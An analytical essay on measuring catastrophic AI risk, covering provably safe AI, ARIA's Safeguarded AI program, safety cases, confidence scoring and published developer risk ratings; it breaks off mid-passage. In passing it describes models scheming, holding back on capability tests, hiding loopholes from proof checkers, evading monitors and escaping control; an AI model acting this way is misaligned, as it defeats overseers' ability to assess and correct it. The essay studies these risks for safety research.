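Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that only proof can guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. They reason that an AGI's computations endanger people only if they lead to harmful actions. They believe that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions are allowed. People could then require even an AI that nobody understands to prove that each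 action it recommends is allowed.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code. A person could therefore trust a proof from an untrustworthy superintelligence after checking it, even if they couldn't have found the proof themselves.

Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the hardware, because attackers have hacked verified software by exploiting the physics of the chips that run it. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data in the next row. Their proposals include chips that provably work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

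The claim that only mathematical proof can guarantee safety is hard to defend. Tests can't guarantee it, but neither can a proof about the physical world unless its model of the world is certain to be right. Dalrymple and colleagues more cautiously recommend a portfolio of methods and accept that their own approach may not be the only route to a quantitative guarantee.

In the *Provably Safe AI* talk, Tegmark also called for a ban on AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds and compared this to the rules for selling drugs. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials, not mathematical proof, so the comparison supports a demand for numbers better than a demand for proof.

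### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody will soon be able to represent the relevant parts of the world as such a system. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs would not make the landing software fail. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer's transistors would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Removing every software fault would therefore reduce a 50% chance of failure to about 40%.

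Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that could verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus would do might mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that such proofs would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

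*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more philosophical objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof based on today's physics could become irrelevant when physics is next revised. This is less of a concern in engineering, because today's theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues would require the AI to keep to those conditions. They acknowledge a more practical problem. Physical laws alone aren't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on details of human cells that someone has to measure.

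Even with a perfect model of the world, developers would still have to decide what to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition, under which an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an AI advises a company to close a factory that would otherwise go bankrupt in two years. The advice may count as harmful if the default is that the workers keep their jobs, but may not if the default is bankruptcy. Someone has to choose the default and put a value on every outcome, for every kind of decision the AI might make. Dalrymple and colleagues say this would be very difficult in a complex model.

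A simpler measure used in place of harm can also fail once an AI optimizes for it. The dam's specification forbids an overflow, so the AI could satisfy it by opening every gate at once and flooding the town downstream.

### The advocates' replies

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can be conservative, covering a range of possibilities without predicting which will occur. A model of a dam, for example, can allow for any inflow up to a limit without forecasting the rain. Engineers can treat human behavior the same way, by requiring the AI's plan to be safe whatever people do within a stated range.

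This works well for water, but people can respond in far more ways. If the model allowed readers to respond to a chatbot's message in any possible way, some reader could always use the message to do harm, so the verifier would have to reject every message. If the model allowed only reasonable responses, the proof would not cover the people most likely to cause a catastrophe.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. But proving safety is harder than attacking, because a proof has to cover every plan that might work and an attacker needs to find only one. An attacker also needs less foresight, since a person can start an epidemic without being able to predict how it will spread.

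A better approach is to prove something narrower. Proving that a DNA synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens requires no model of the human body, and engineers could plausibly verify the synthesizer's software. The proof wouldn't cover an unlisted pathogen, or someone who orders short fragments and joins them later. But the synthesizer would still block an easy way to get a listed pathogen's DNA, whether or not the customer, or the AI advising the customer, was honest.

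In a reply to Dickson's essay, Omohundro agreed with most of its specific points but not its conclusions. Omohundro expects more powerful adversaries and much more mathematically capable AI over the next decade, so the past rarity of such proofs may be a poor guide to the future.

### The British experiment

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program first directed by Dalrymple. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use frontier AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Success might build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks each action before it takes effect. In April 2025, nine teams received funding to develop such guarantees for particular applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding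 to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

That November, ARIA canceled the part of the program that would have developed specialized AI for this work and moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so general-purpose models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

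The agency later also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer alternative to general-purpose chat access, on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress disproved that hypothesis.

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple and published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time, so the program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

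The program runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the new projects. The earlier work mostly laid foundations. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than fifteen theoretical projects, several now closed, on subjects such as representing different kinds of uncertainty. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the process. Under the new plan, the program promises guarantees for things that AI produces, such as code and control systems, but not a bound on the risk from a frontier model.

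ARIA's reasons for abandoning gatekeepers expose a weakness in the idea, though a failed trial was not one of them. A gatekeeper limits only the actions that pass through it. If people can also use the same model through an ordinary chat window, a proof about the gatekeeper doesn't limit what they do there.

### Cheap proofs

Until recently, the labor that proofs required was reason enough to doubt these plans. At seL4's rate, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,900 person-years. AI has quickly reduced that labor. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which the success rate of off-the-shelf AI models at writing verified code ranged from 27% to 82%, depending on the proof language.

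By late 2026, AI was verifying software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs show that the programs won't crash or misuse memory when started from any of 239 specified entry points. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a modeled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

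In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) describe how AI agents proved that the core code of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, has several security properties. One is that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read past messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because a small program called a kernel checked them. But the proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people do have to trust, which contain the specifications and a mathematical description of how the processor behaves.

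AI has also proved VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about the difficulty of certain algebraic calculations that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs. Both came with versions for Lean, the proof checker that Google's team also used. A mathematical conjecture is the ideal case for proof because it is about mathematical objects, so proving it doesn't require an accurate description of the outside world. These proofs are therefore good evidence that AI can find very hard proofs, but no evidence that anyone can write an accurate model of a city or a virus.

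Dickson doubted in 2024 that AI would do much to improve formal models of the world before it was too late. The proofs of 2026 don't settle whether it will, but they remove most of the objection that proofs take too much effort to produce. Ammann points out that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must then audit carefully.

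AI can also suggest specifications and look for cases they miss. In Google's project, an AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. But a proof checker protects only against invalid proofs. If a misaligned AI hid a loophole in a specification, the checker would still accept a valid proof that the system met it.

### The part of the risk outside the proof

Let p be the proved upper bound on the probability of disaster according to the world model and the specification. Let q be the probability that either of them fails to match reality in a way that matters. If both match, the chance of a real disaster is at most p. If they don't, the proof gives no protection, so the cautious assumption is that disaster follows. Therefore

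real risk ≤ p + q.

This is Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments, assuming that any flaw makes the catastrophe certain. Suppose the dam's engineers prove that the chance of an overflow is at most one in a million a year, and allow a 1% chance that they have left out something important, such as a weak dam upstream. The bound on the real risk is then 1.0001%. Even if they proved that the chance of an overflow was zero, the bound would still be 1%.

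The engineers could lower the figure by showing that most mismatches are harmless, but the proof can't show that either, so they would need separate evidence.

Small errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model then stays safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

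(1 − ε)^n.

If ε, the bound on the risk of catastrophe from each action, is one in a million and the AI acts once a minute, the guaranteed chance of avoiding catastrophe for a year is only 59%. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000 a year, ε would have to be below about 1 in 5 billion. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for short periods and verifying it again before each renewal. This makes the proofs easier and gives engineers a chance to correct the model, but without such corrections the risk would still accumulate over the year.

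Developers still have to use testing, past records and expert judgment to estimate q. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents that learn their own world models and detect where these differ from reality. Measuring such errors would help, but measurements from ordinary years provide little evidence about a flood that comes once in 10,000 years. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore includes the match between the verified model and the real system among the things developers should establish when they use a proof as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

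Monitoring can reduce the part of q that matters. If a sensor shows water arriving faster than the model allows, a simple backup system can take over the gates. If it takes over in time for 90% of mismatches, the part of q that matters falls from 1% to 0.1%. Monitoring doesn't help when the disaster itself is the first visible sign of a mismatch, which could easily happen with a misaligned AI that knew what the monitors measured.

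How small q can be depends mostly on what the proof is about. Nobody could defend a q anywhere near 1 in 10,000 for a proof about a model of how society would respond to a new AI system. For access controls on a developer's servers, the main worries are faulty hardware, mistaken permissions and gaps in the specification. Engineers have long experience with these, so a developer might justify a fairly low bound on the chance that a model breaks through the controls. That bound wouldn't cover the chance that a model persuades an employee to carry a copy of it out on a disk.

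## Safety cases and attempts to measure confidence in them

A safety case is a step-by-step argument from evidence to the conclusion that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. An AI developer's evidence may include test results, expert judgments and perhaps a proof about its access controls, none of which shows by itself that a model is safe. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to carmaking, health care and other fields, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

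### How a safety case is built

The developer starts with a top claim, divides it into sub-claims that together imply it, and keeps dividing until each claim is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or the step between the two. The burden of proof is on the developer, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

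Suppose a developer claims that, for the next six months, its model can't give a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. In outline, the case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the main ways a novice might use the model | Specialists' analysis of possible misuse | Novices may find a way the specialists missed |
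| A model that fails the test tasks could not give enough help in reality | Experts' comparison of the tests with real work | The tests may leave out a kind of help that matters |
| The model fails the test tasks | Test scores | The graders may have made mistakes |
| The scores reflect the model's full ability | Scores after extra training on the tasks | The model may have held back |
| The model will not become more capable within six months | Monitoring, and a wide margin below the danger level | New software tools may make it more useful |

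The top claim follows only if all five sub-claims are true. A developer that published only test scores would give evidence for the third and leave readers to assume the other four.

A defeater can challenge a safety case's claims, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claims. If a novice in a supervised trial did dangerously well with the model's help, that would contradict the top claim. A grading mistake would make the evidence unreliable. If the scores were accurate but the tests had little to do with real weapons work, the conclusion wouldn't follow from the evidence.

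### Proposals and sketches since 2024

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sorts the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four types, illustrated with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control, meaning safeguards), or because the robber would not steal it (trustworthiness). The head of a security company may also vouch for the diamond's safety (deference, which for AI means relying on the word of a credible AI adviser).

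Clymer and colleagues expected developers to need the later types as models improved. They rated tests for dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but only for weaker models, because a model able to automate half of all mental work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. Two years later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that inability arguments would probably no longer work for the most capable systems. The developer of such a model would have to replace the case in the table with one showing that a determined novice couldn't get past the model's safeguards.

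*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024) proposes that every safety case should state its scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Its example objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10 million a year. The supporting evidence is capability tests, expert consultation, forecasts and reports from people who tried to make the model misbehave. The paper offers this example only as a sketch and doesn't explain how such evidence could support so small a number. It also acknowledges that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners think they do.

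The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority in 2024. Its researchers and their collaborators have since written a template for arguing that a model can't help with cyberattacks, a sketch of a safety case that relies on controlling a model that may be misaligned, and a sketch of one that relies on debate between AI models. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, and Anthropic have also published sketches. When Feakins and colleagues listed this work, they noted that none of it had gone through formal peer review.

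In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked them.

### A number inside the claim

A developer can include a probability in the top claim of a safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried this in a trial case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The top claim is that the agent's chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Any death or any loss above $10 million counts as unacceptable, a threshold far below most definitions of catastrophe.

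The team divided this limit between harm involving human malice and harm without it, at 1 in 20,000 each. It then split the no-malice share between the agent's mistakes and its scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each.

These figures are a planned budget. Engineers could use them to determine how well each safeguard has to work, but nobody had measured whether any safeguard worked that well. The team lists among its unresolved defeaters the objection that the 1 in 10,000 figure has no derivation and no confidence assessment. The draft also allots the entire scheming budget to harm that comes through the robots' code, which leaves nothing for harm the agent might do to the company's other systems. The team had not settled that division or gathered the evidence for the new safeguards, and it concluded only that the company might reasonably pay for further work.

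### A number attached to the claim

The other approach is to estimate how likely each claim is to be true and combine the estimates. Suppose a case depends on ten claims, each 95% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60,

or about 60%. If nothing is known about how they are related, the worst possibility is that the doubts never overlap. Ten doubts of 5% then add up to 50%, so the guaranteed minimum for the whole case is 50%. At the other extreme, all ten claims might fail together or not at all, which would make the case 95% likely to hold.

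In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure confidence in part of a safety case about cyberattacks, using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. That part had only seven components, and each needed about 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. One component was a claim that the developer would take its model offline within a day of learning that the case's top claim was false. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that executives would give up the revenue that quickly.

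Overall confidence was much lower with less demanding figures. Barrett, Fox and colleagues assumed for illustration that the evidence made three of the claims 60%, 90% and 80% likely, and also allowed for doubt about the assumptions linking them. Multiplying the probabilities gave an overall confidence of 20%, while adding up the doubts gave a minimum confidence of zero.

Both calculations lower the score with every claim a developer adds, because each claim adds some doubt. A developer that leaves its shakiest assumptions unstated will therefore get a higher score than one that lists them. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust the result by hand to compensate, but the score then depends on how generous they are.

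A developer can legitimately raise overall confidence in a safety case by finding a second argument that would be enough alone. If each of two arguments has a 90% chance of being sound and they fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. But arguments about AI often share a weakness. For example, Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and of situational awareness both used simplified tasks as a stand-in for real conditions, so one flaw in that approach could undermine both sets of results.

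### Where the probabilities come from

Assurance 2.0 asks how much a piece of evidence should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose reviewers are 80% sure, before any tests, that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model without the ability would fail the tests 95% of the time. A model with it might fail half the time, because the testers didn't bring the ability out or because the model recognized the test and held back. If the model fails, the reviewers' confidence should rise to

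(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.88,

or 88%. Most of that was there before the test. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, the same result would raise their confidence to almost 99%. Reviewers therefore need to know how often the tests would miss a real ability, and a low score can't tell them that.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues also tried to make the estimates more reproducible by having AI models supply them. Fifty copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played experts such as economists and policy analysts and revised their answers over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, their probabilities were better calibrated than those of people on the forecasting site Metaculus.

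The researchers then asked the simulated experts about eight defeaters to the cyberattack case. The experts gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being valid, including the worry that evaluators under pressure would choose biased tasks. They gave the eighth, that a model might scheme its way past the tests, a 19% chance. If the eight were independent, the chance that none was valid would be about 1 in 3,700. A developer would be expected to fix many of these problems before relying on the case, so the result mainly shows how much work the template still needed.

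When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the method is repeatable, but not necessarily that it is accurate, because fifty copies of one model may share blind spots. Today's models forecast much better, but copies of one model may still share blind spots.

Safety engineers have long doubted such methods. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews in which only 1 of 19 practitioners had a positive opinion of numerical confidence and 13 had a negative one. An earlier review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found that some proposed techniques gave implausible results, and that their inventors had usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Even Bloomfield and Rushby think the totals mean little in absolute terms and recommend using them only for comparisons, such as finding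 the weakest part of an argument.

*Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting doubts about a safety case, warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create "an illusion of rigor". It recommends recording why the developer took each doubt seriously or dismissed it, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. This record gives outsiders more to evaluate than a percentage does.

### Why confidence is not the probability of harm

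Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare a safety case to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day and such predictions have been wrong 1 time in 20, people can be 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability and would be the same if the forecast were for a 10% chance of rain. Forecasters can check their record every evening, but nobody has a comparable record for safety cases about AI catastrophes.

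As Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments implies, the risk of catastrophe depends partly on how dangerous the model would be if the argument for its safety failed. A developer can argue badly for the safety of a harmless model, so a case that is 60% likely to be sound does not imply a 40% chance of catastrophe. If such a case would establish a risk of 1 in 10,000 when sound, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,200 if an unsound case would mean a risk of 1 in 1,000, and about 1 in 25 if it would mean a risk of 1 in 10.

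A developer can also raise its confidence by making a weaker claim. It might be 50% confident that a model poses no risk of a cyber disaster, 80% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 and 99% confident that it is below 1 in 10. The 99% figure sounds the most reassuring but goes with the weakest claim. Readers can't compare two developers' confidence figures unless both made the same claim.

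### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. Advocates such as Clymer and Buhl recommend safety cases partly because other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this reason no longer holds if the AI version leaves out the techniques those industries rely on.

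Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases focus on the moment of release. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly, they write, because of decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they have looked for dangerous behavior and not found it.

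Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believed. They take the term from an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the people who wrote it missed the dangers that led to the fire on board.

Some of their other criticisms matter less. For example, they object that the cyberattack template supports one claim directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Adding the argument would make the template easier to check but wouldn't provide more information about the model.

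They would have developers list hazards, then remove each one if possible and reduce it if not. A hazard log would record what the developer did about each danger, and a named person would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For biological and similar weapons, this might mean filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests and adding safeguards for the requests that still got through. Their example case covers such weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned model pretends to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, the case includes evidence from development, release and the period afterward.

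This would improve the case in the table above. If the developer could show that it had removed the relevant biology from the training data, it would have evidence that didn't depend on the model's behavior in tests. If the model detected the tests and underperformed, the test scores might be misleading, but the record of its training data would be unaffected. The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because an aircraft engineer can usually explain how a second pump prevents a particular failure, while AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behavior.

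The changes would not produce a numerical bound either. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. They favor the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A developer could satisfy this principle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster remaining, if nobody knew a practicable way to reduce it. British nuclear regulators avoid this problem by also setting an upper limit on the risk of death. A regulator would need an estimate of the risk to apply such a limit to AI.

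### Paying someone to argue the other side

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and often their employer does too. Barrett, Fox and colleagues worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Even an honest team that expects its model to be harmless might choose tests that are too hard for the model and take its failure as proof.

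The usual remedy is to appoint people to attack the argument. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators commission a "risk case" from outside experts and consider it alongside the developer's safety case. They want regulators to fund these experts so that at least as much expert effort goes into finding dangers as into arguing that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues object that British defense authorities reviewed risk cases and rejected them. But they note that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is only weak evidence against using both.

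*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months trying to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They found that Google DeepMind had never defined "severe harm", so they supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.

The reviewers then challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody had tried to hide anything. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, but it is enough to show that ordinary oversight can let a disastrous change through. A misaligned model with the right access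 and a little luck might cause severe harm without much stealth.

The reviewers also wrote three counter-arguments. The first was that the tests could not establish that the model lacked the relevant abilities, partly because nobody had ruled out that it was underperforming on purpose. The second was that human oversight might not work on AI systems, which can act faster than people and produce more than people can read. The third was that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organization that built it. They concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

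They chose not to turn these judgments into probabilities because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. Another reason was that the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing, which no formula for combining results could settle. Google DeepMind had given no confidence figure of its own, and it was unclear whether the company had relied on the safety case when it released the model or had written it only as research.

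Whether surviving such an attack should make a case more credible than it was before is a question that Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave open. Probability theory suggests that it should, if the critics would probably have found a serious flaw. Suppose a case has a 20% chance of containing one, and the critics find 70% of serious flaws. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07,

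or 7%. If they had so little access that they would find only 10% of flaws, it falls only to about 18%.

A regulator could estimate how often the critics catch errors by planting some in a safety case and counting how many they find. SaferAI's researchers tested a reviewer in a similar way, by inserting false probabilities into a set of estimates. This would give a safety case some of the track record it now lacks, though the rate would apply only to the kinds of error that were planted.

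## The risk ratings that developers have published

Most safety cases for AI are still sketches or deal with one narrow danger. Anthropic regularly publishes a broader assessment of the catastrophic risk from the models it runs. Anthropic words its conclusions in phrases such as "very low", so an outsider who wants to know whether the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year has to work out what the phrases mean.

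### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025 on the risk that a misaligned model might sabotage the work people give it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that the company had deployed by that summer and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that their misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic withheld some passages from the public, but showed them to an internal review team and to METR and asked both whether it was right to withhold them (Anthropic, *2025 pilot risk report*, 2025).

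Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it was becoming harder to rule out that a new model had crossed the company's capability threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments involved were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore promised to continue writing sabotage reports, one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

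Anthropic's wider *Risk Report* followed that month (February 2026). It covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff can use, and rates four threats. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that its models would help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and new kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

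In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The company still rated the risk as very low, but higher than for its earlier models. Three days later, it corrected the document to clarify that some statements about risk applied only to failures like those it had found in this model, and that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Neither correction changed the rating, but each reduced what readers could infer from it.

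Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) then raised the rating for misalignment to "low". It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, Model 2, as they stood on July 15. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September, when it released the next version of Mythos, Anthropic attributed the higher rating to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

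The rating changed only once in ten months, from "very low" to "low", but the risk may also have changed within a category. Suppose "very low" covers everything below 1 in 1,000. The risk could then have risen almost a hundredfold between October and April, from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 in 1,000, and still been rated "very low". Anthropic did say in April that the risk had gone up, which readers couldn't have learned from the rating alone, but it didn't say by how much.

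The ratings also describe slightly different dangers. In February, Anthropic included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible causes of sabotage. The August analysis leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code, and deals only with misalignment. But it refers to actions that raise the risk of "significantly harmful" outcomes, whereas the February report referred to "catastrophic" ones. The new rating is therefore not a simple update of the old one, because its scope is narrower in one respect and wider in another.

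Anthropic also revised one of its February ratings in August, raising the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats from May 2025 until April 2026, so the February rating dates from that period. One of four ratings therefore lasted less than six months. Four ratings are a tiny sample, but a developer claiming 95% confidence in a numerical bound would have to allow for mistakes of this kind.

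### What the reports measure

Anthropic announced in February that reports under its new policy would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". However, the summary of the first such report gives every rating in words, without a probability.

The August report is unusually frank about why it gives no number for automated research. Anthropic wrote that the probabilities are hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". This is a reasonable reason to leave out a best estimate, but a weaker reason to leave out a range, from which the public could get some idea of how much Anthropic's experts disagree.

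The reports do contain many other figures. In August, for example, Anthropic described a test in which a model must find the root causes of real problems that its researchers had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff entirely. But these figures measure capability, not the chance of a disaster.

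One figure in the February report comes closer. Anthropic said it was worried about sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for instance by a proportional 50% or more. The absolute size of such an increase depends on the starting risk. A 50% increase adds 5 percentage points if the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 10%, but only 0.005 points if it would otherwise be 0.01%. Without the starting figure, a reader can't convert the 50% into an absolute risk. Anthropic was also describing how bad successful sabotage would be, not how likely it was.

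Anthropic also defines absolute risk unusually in these reports, as the risk that would exist across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. This measure is stricter than the total risk from one company's models, and it prevents a developer from looking safe merely because it is small. But it is hypothetical, and a figure for it would not bound the risk from Claude.

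Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and his own ratings are hard to compare. After reading the August report, he was inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". In November, when he discussed the still more capable Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk "remains 'low'". His estimate may have fallen, or he may have come to use the word as Anthropic does. Because the words have no numbers behind them, two people who say "low" could also differ by a factor of 1,000 without knowing it.

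Mowshowitz calls the company's ratings "a function of vibes", meaning that its staff gather a great deal of data and then go by their overall impression. He adds that this usually leads to good decisions. That is quite possible, since a company deciding whether to strengthen its monitoring mainly needs to know that the risk has gone up, and a verbal rating can convey that.

Anthropic also uses its ratings for a harder decision, whether to keep developing and releasing models. In February, it argued that doing so passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, and a one in a million chance amounts to 10. Many people would call both risks "low", but benefits that easily justify the second might not justify the first. Anthropic might be able to justify either risk, but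 it would need a different argument for each.

### How the August report divides the risk

The August report explains much more fully than earlier reports how the misalignment rating is meant to follow from the evidence. Anthropic first defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence what the model does and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's published principles for Claude. A computation can meet this definition even if the model's output looks harmless. Anthropic then defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations with safeguards in place.

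Anthropic divides this total into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk.

Covered risk is the risk of harm from misalignment that arises by accident in training and acts through one of eight pathways the company lists. These include undermining safety research, helping future misaligned models, escaping human control and interfering with government decisions. Uncovered risk is the risk of harm from accidental misalignment through any other pathway. Engineered risk is the risk of harm from misalignment that a person or another AI model introduced on purpose.

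Covered risk has three parts of its own. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models have, usually because it has seen examples. The unknown kind is either pervasive, which means that it would show up across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it would appear only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each of these, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

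risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated.

If all of these quantities had values, the report would be a scenario risk model of the kind that SaferAI builds. In place of values, it has the following verdicts:

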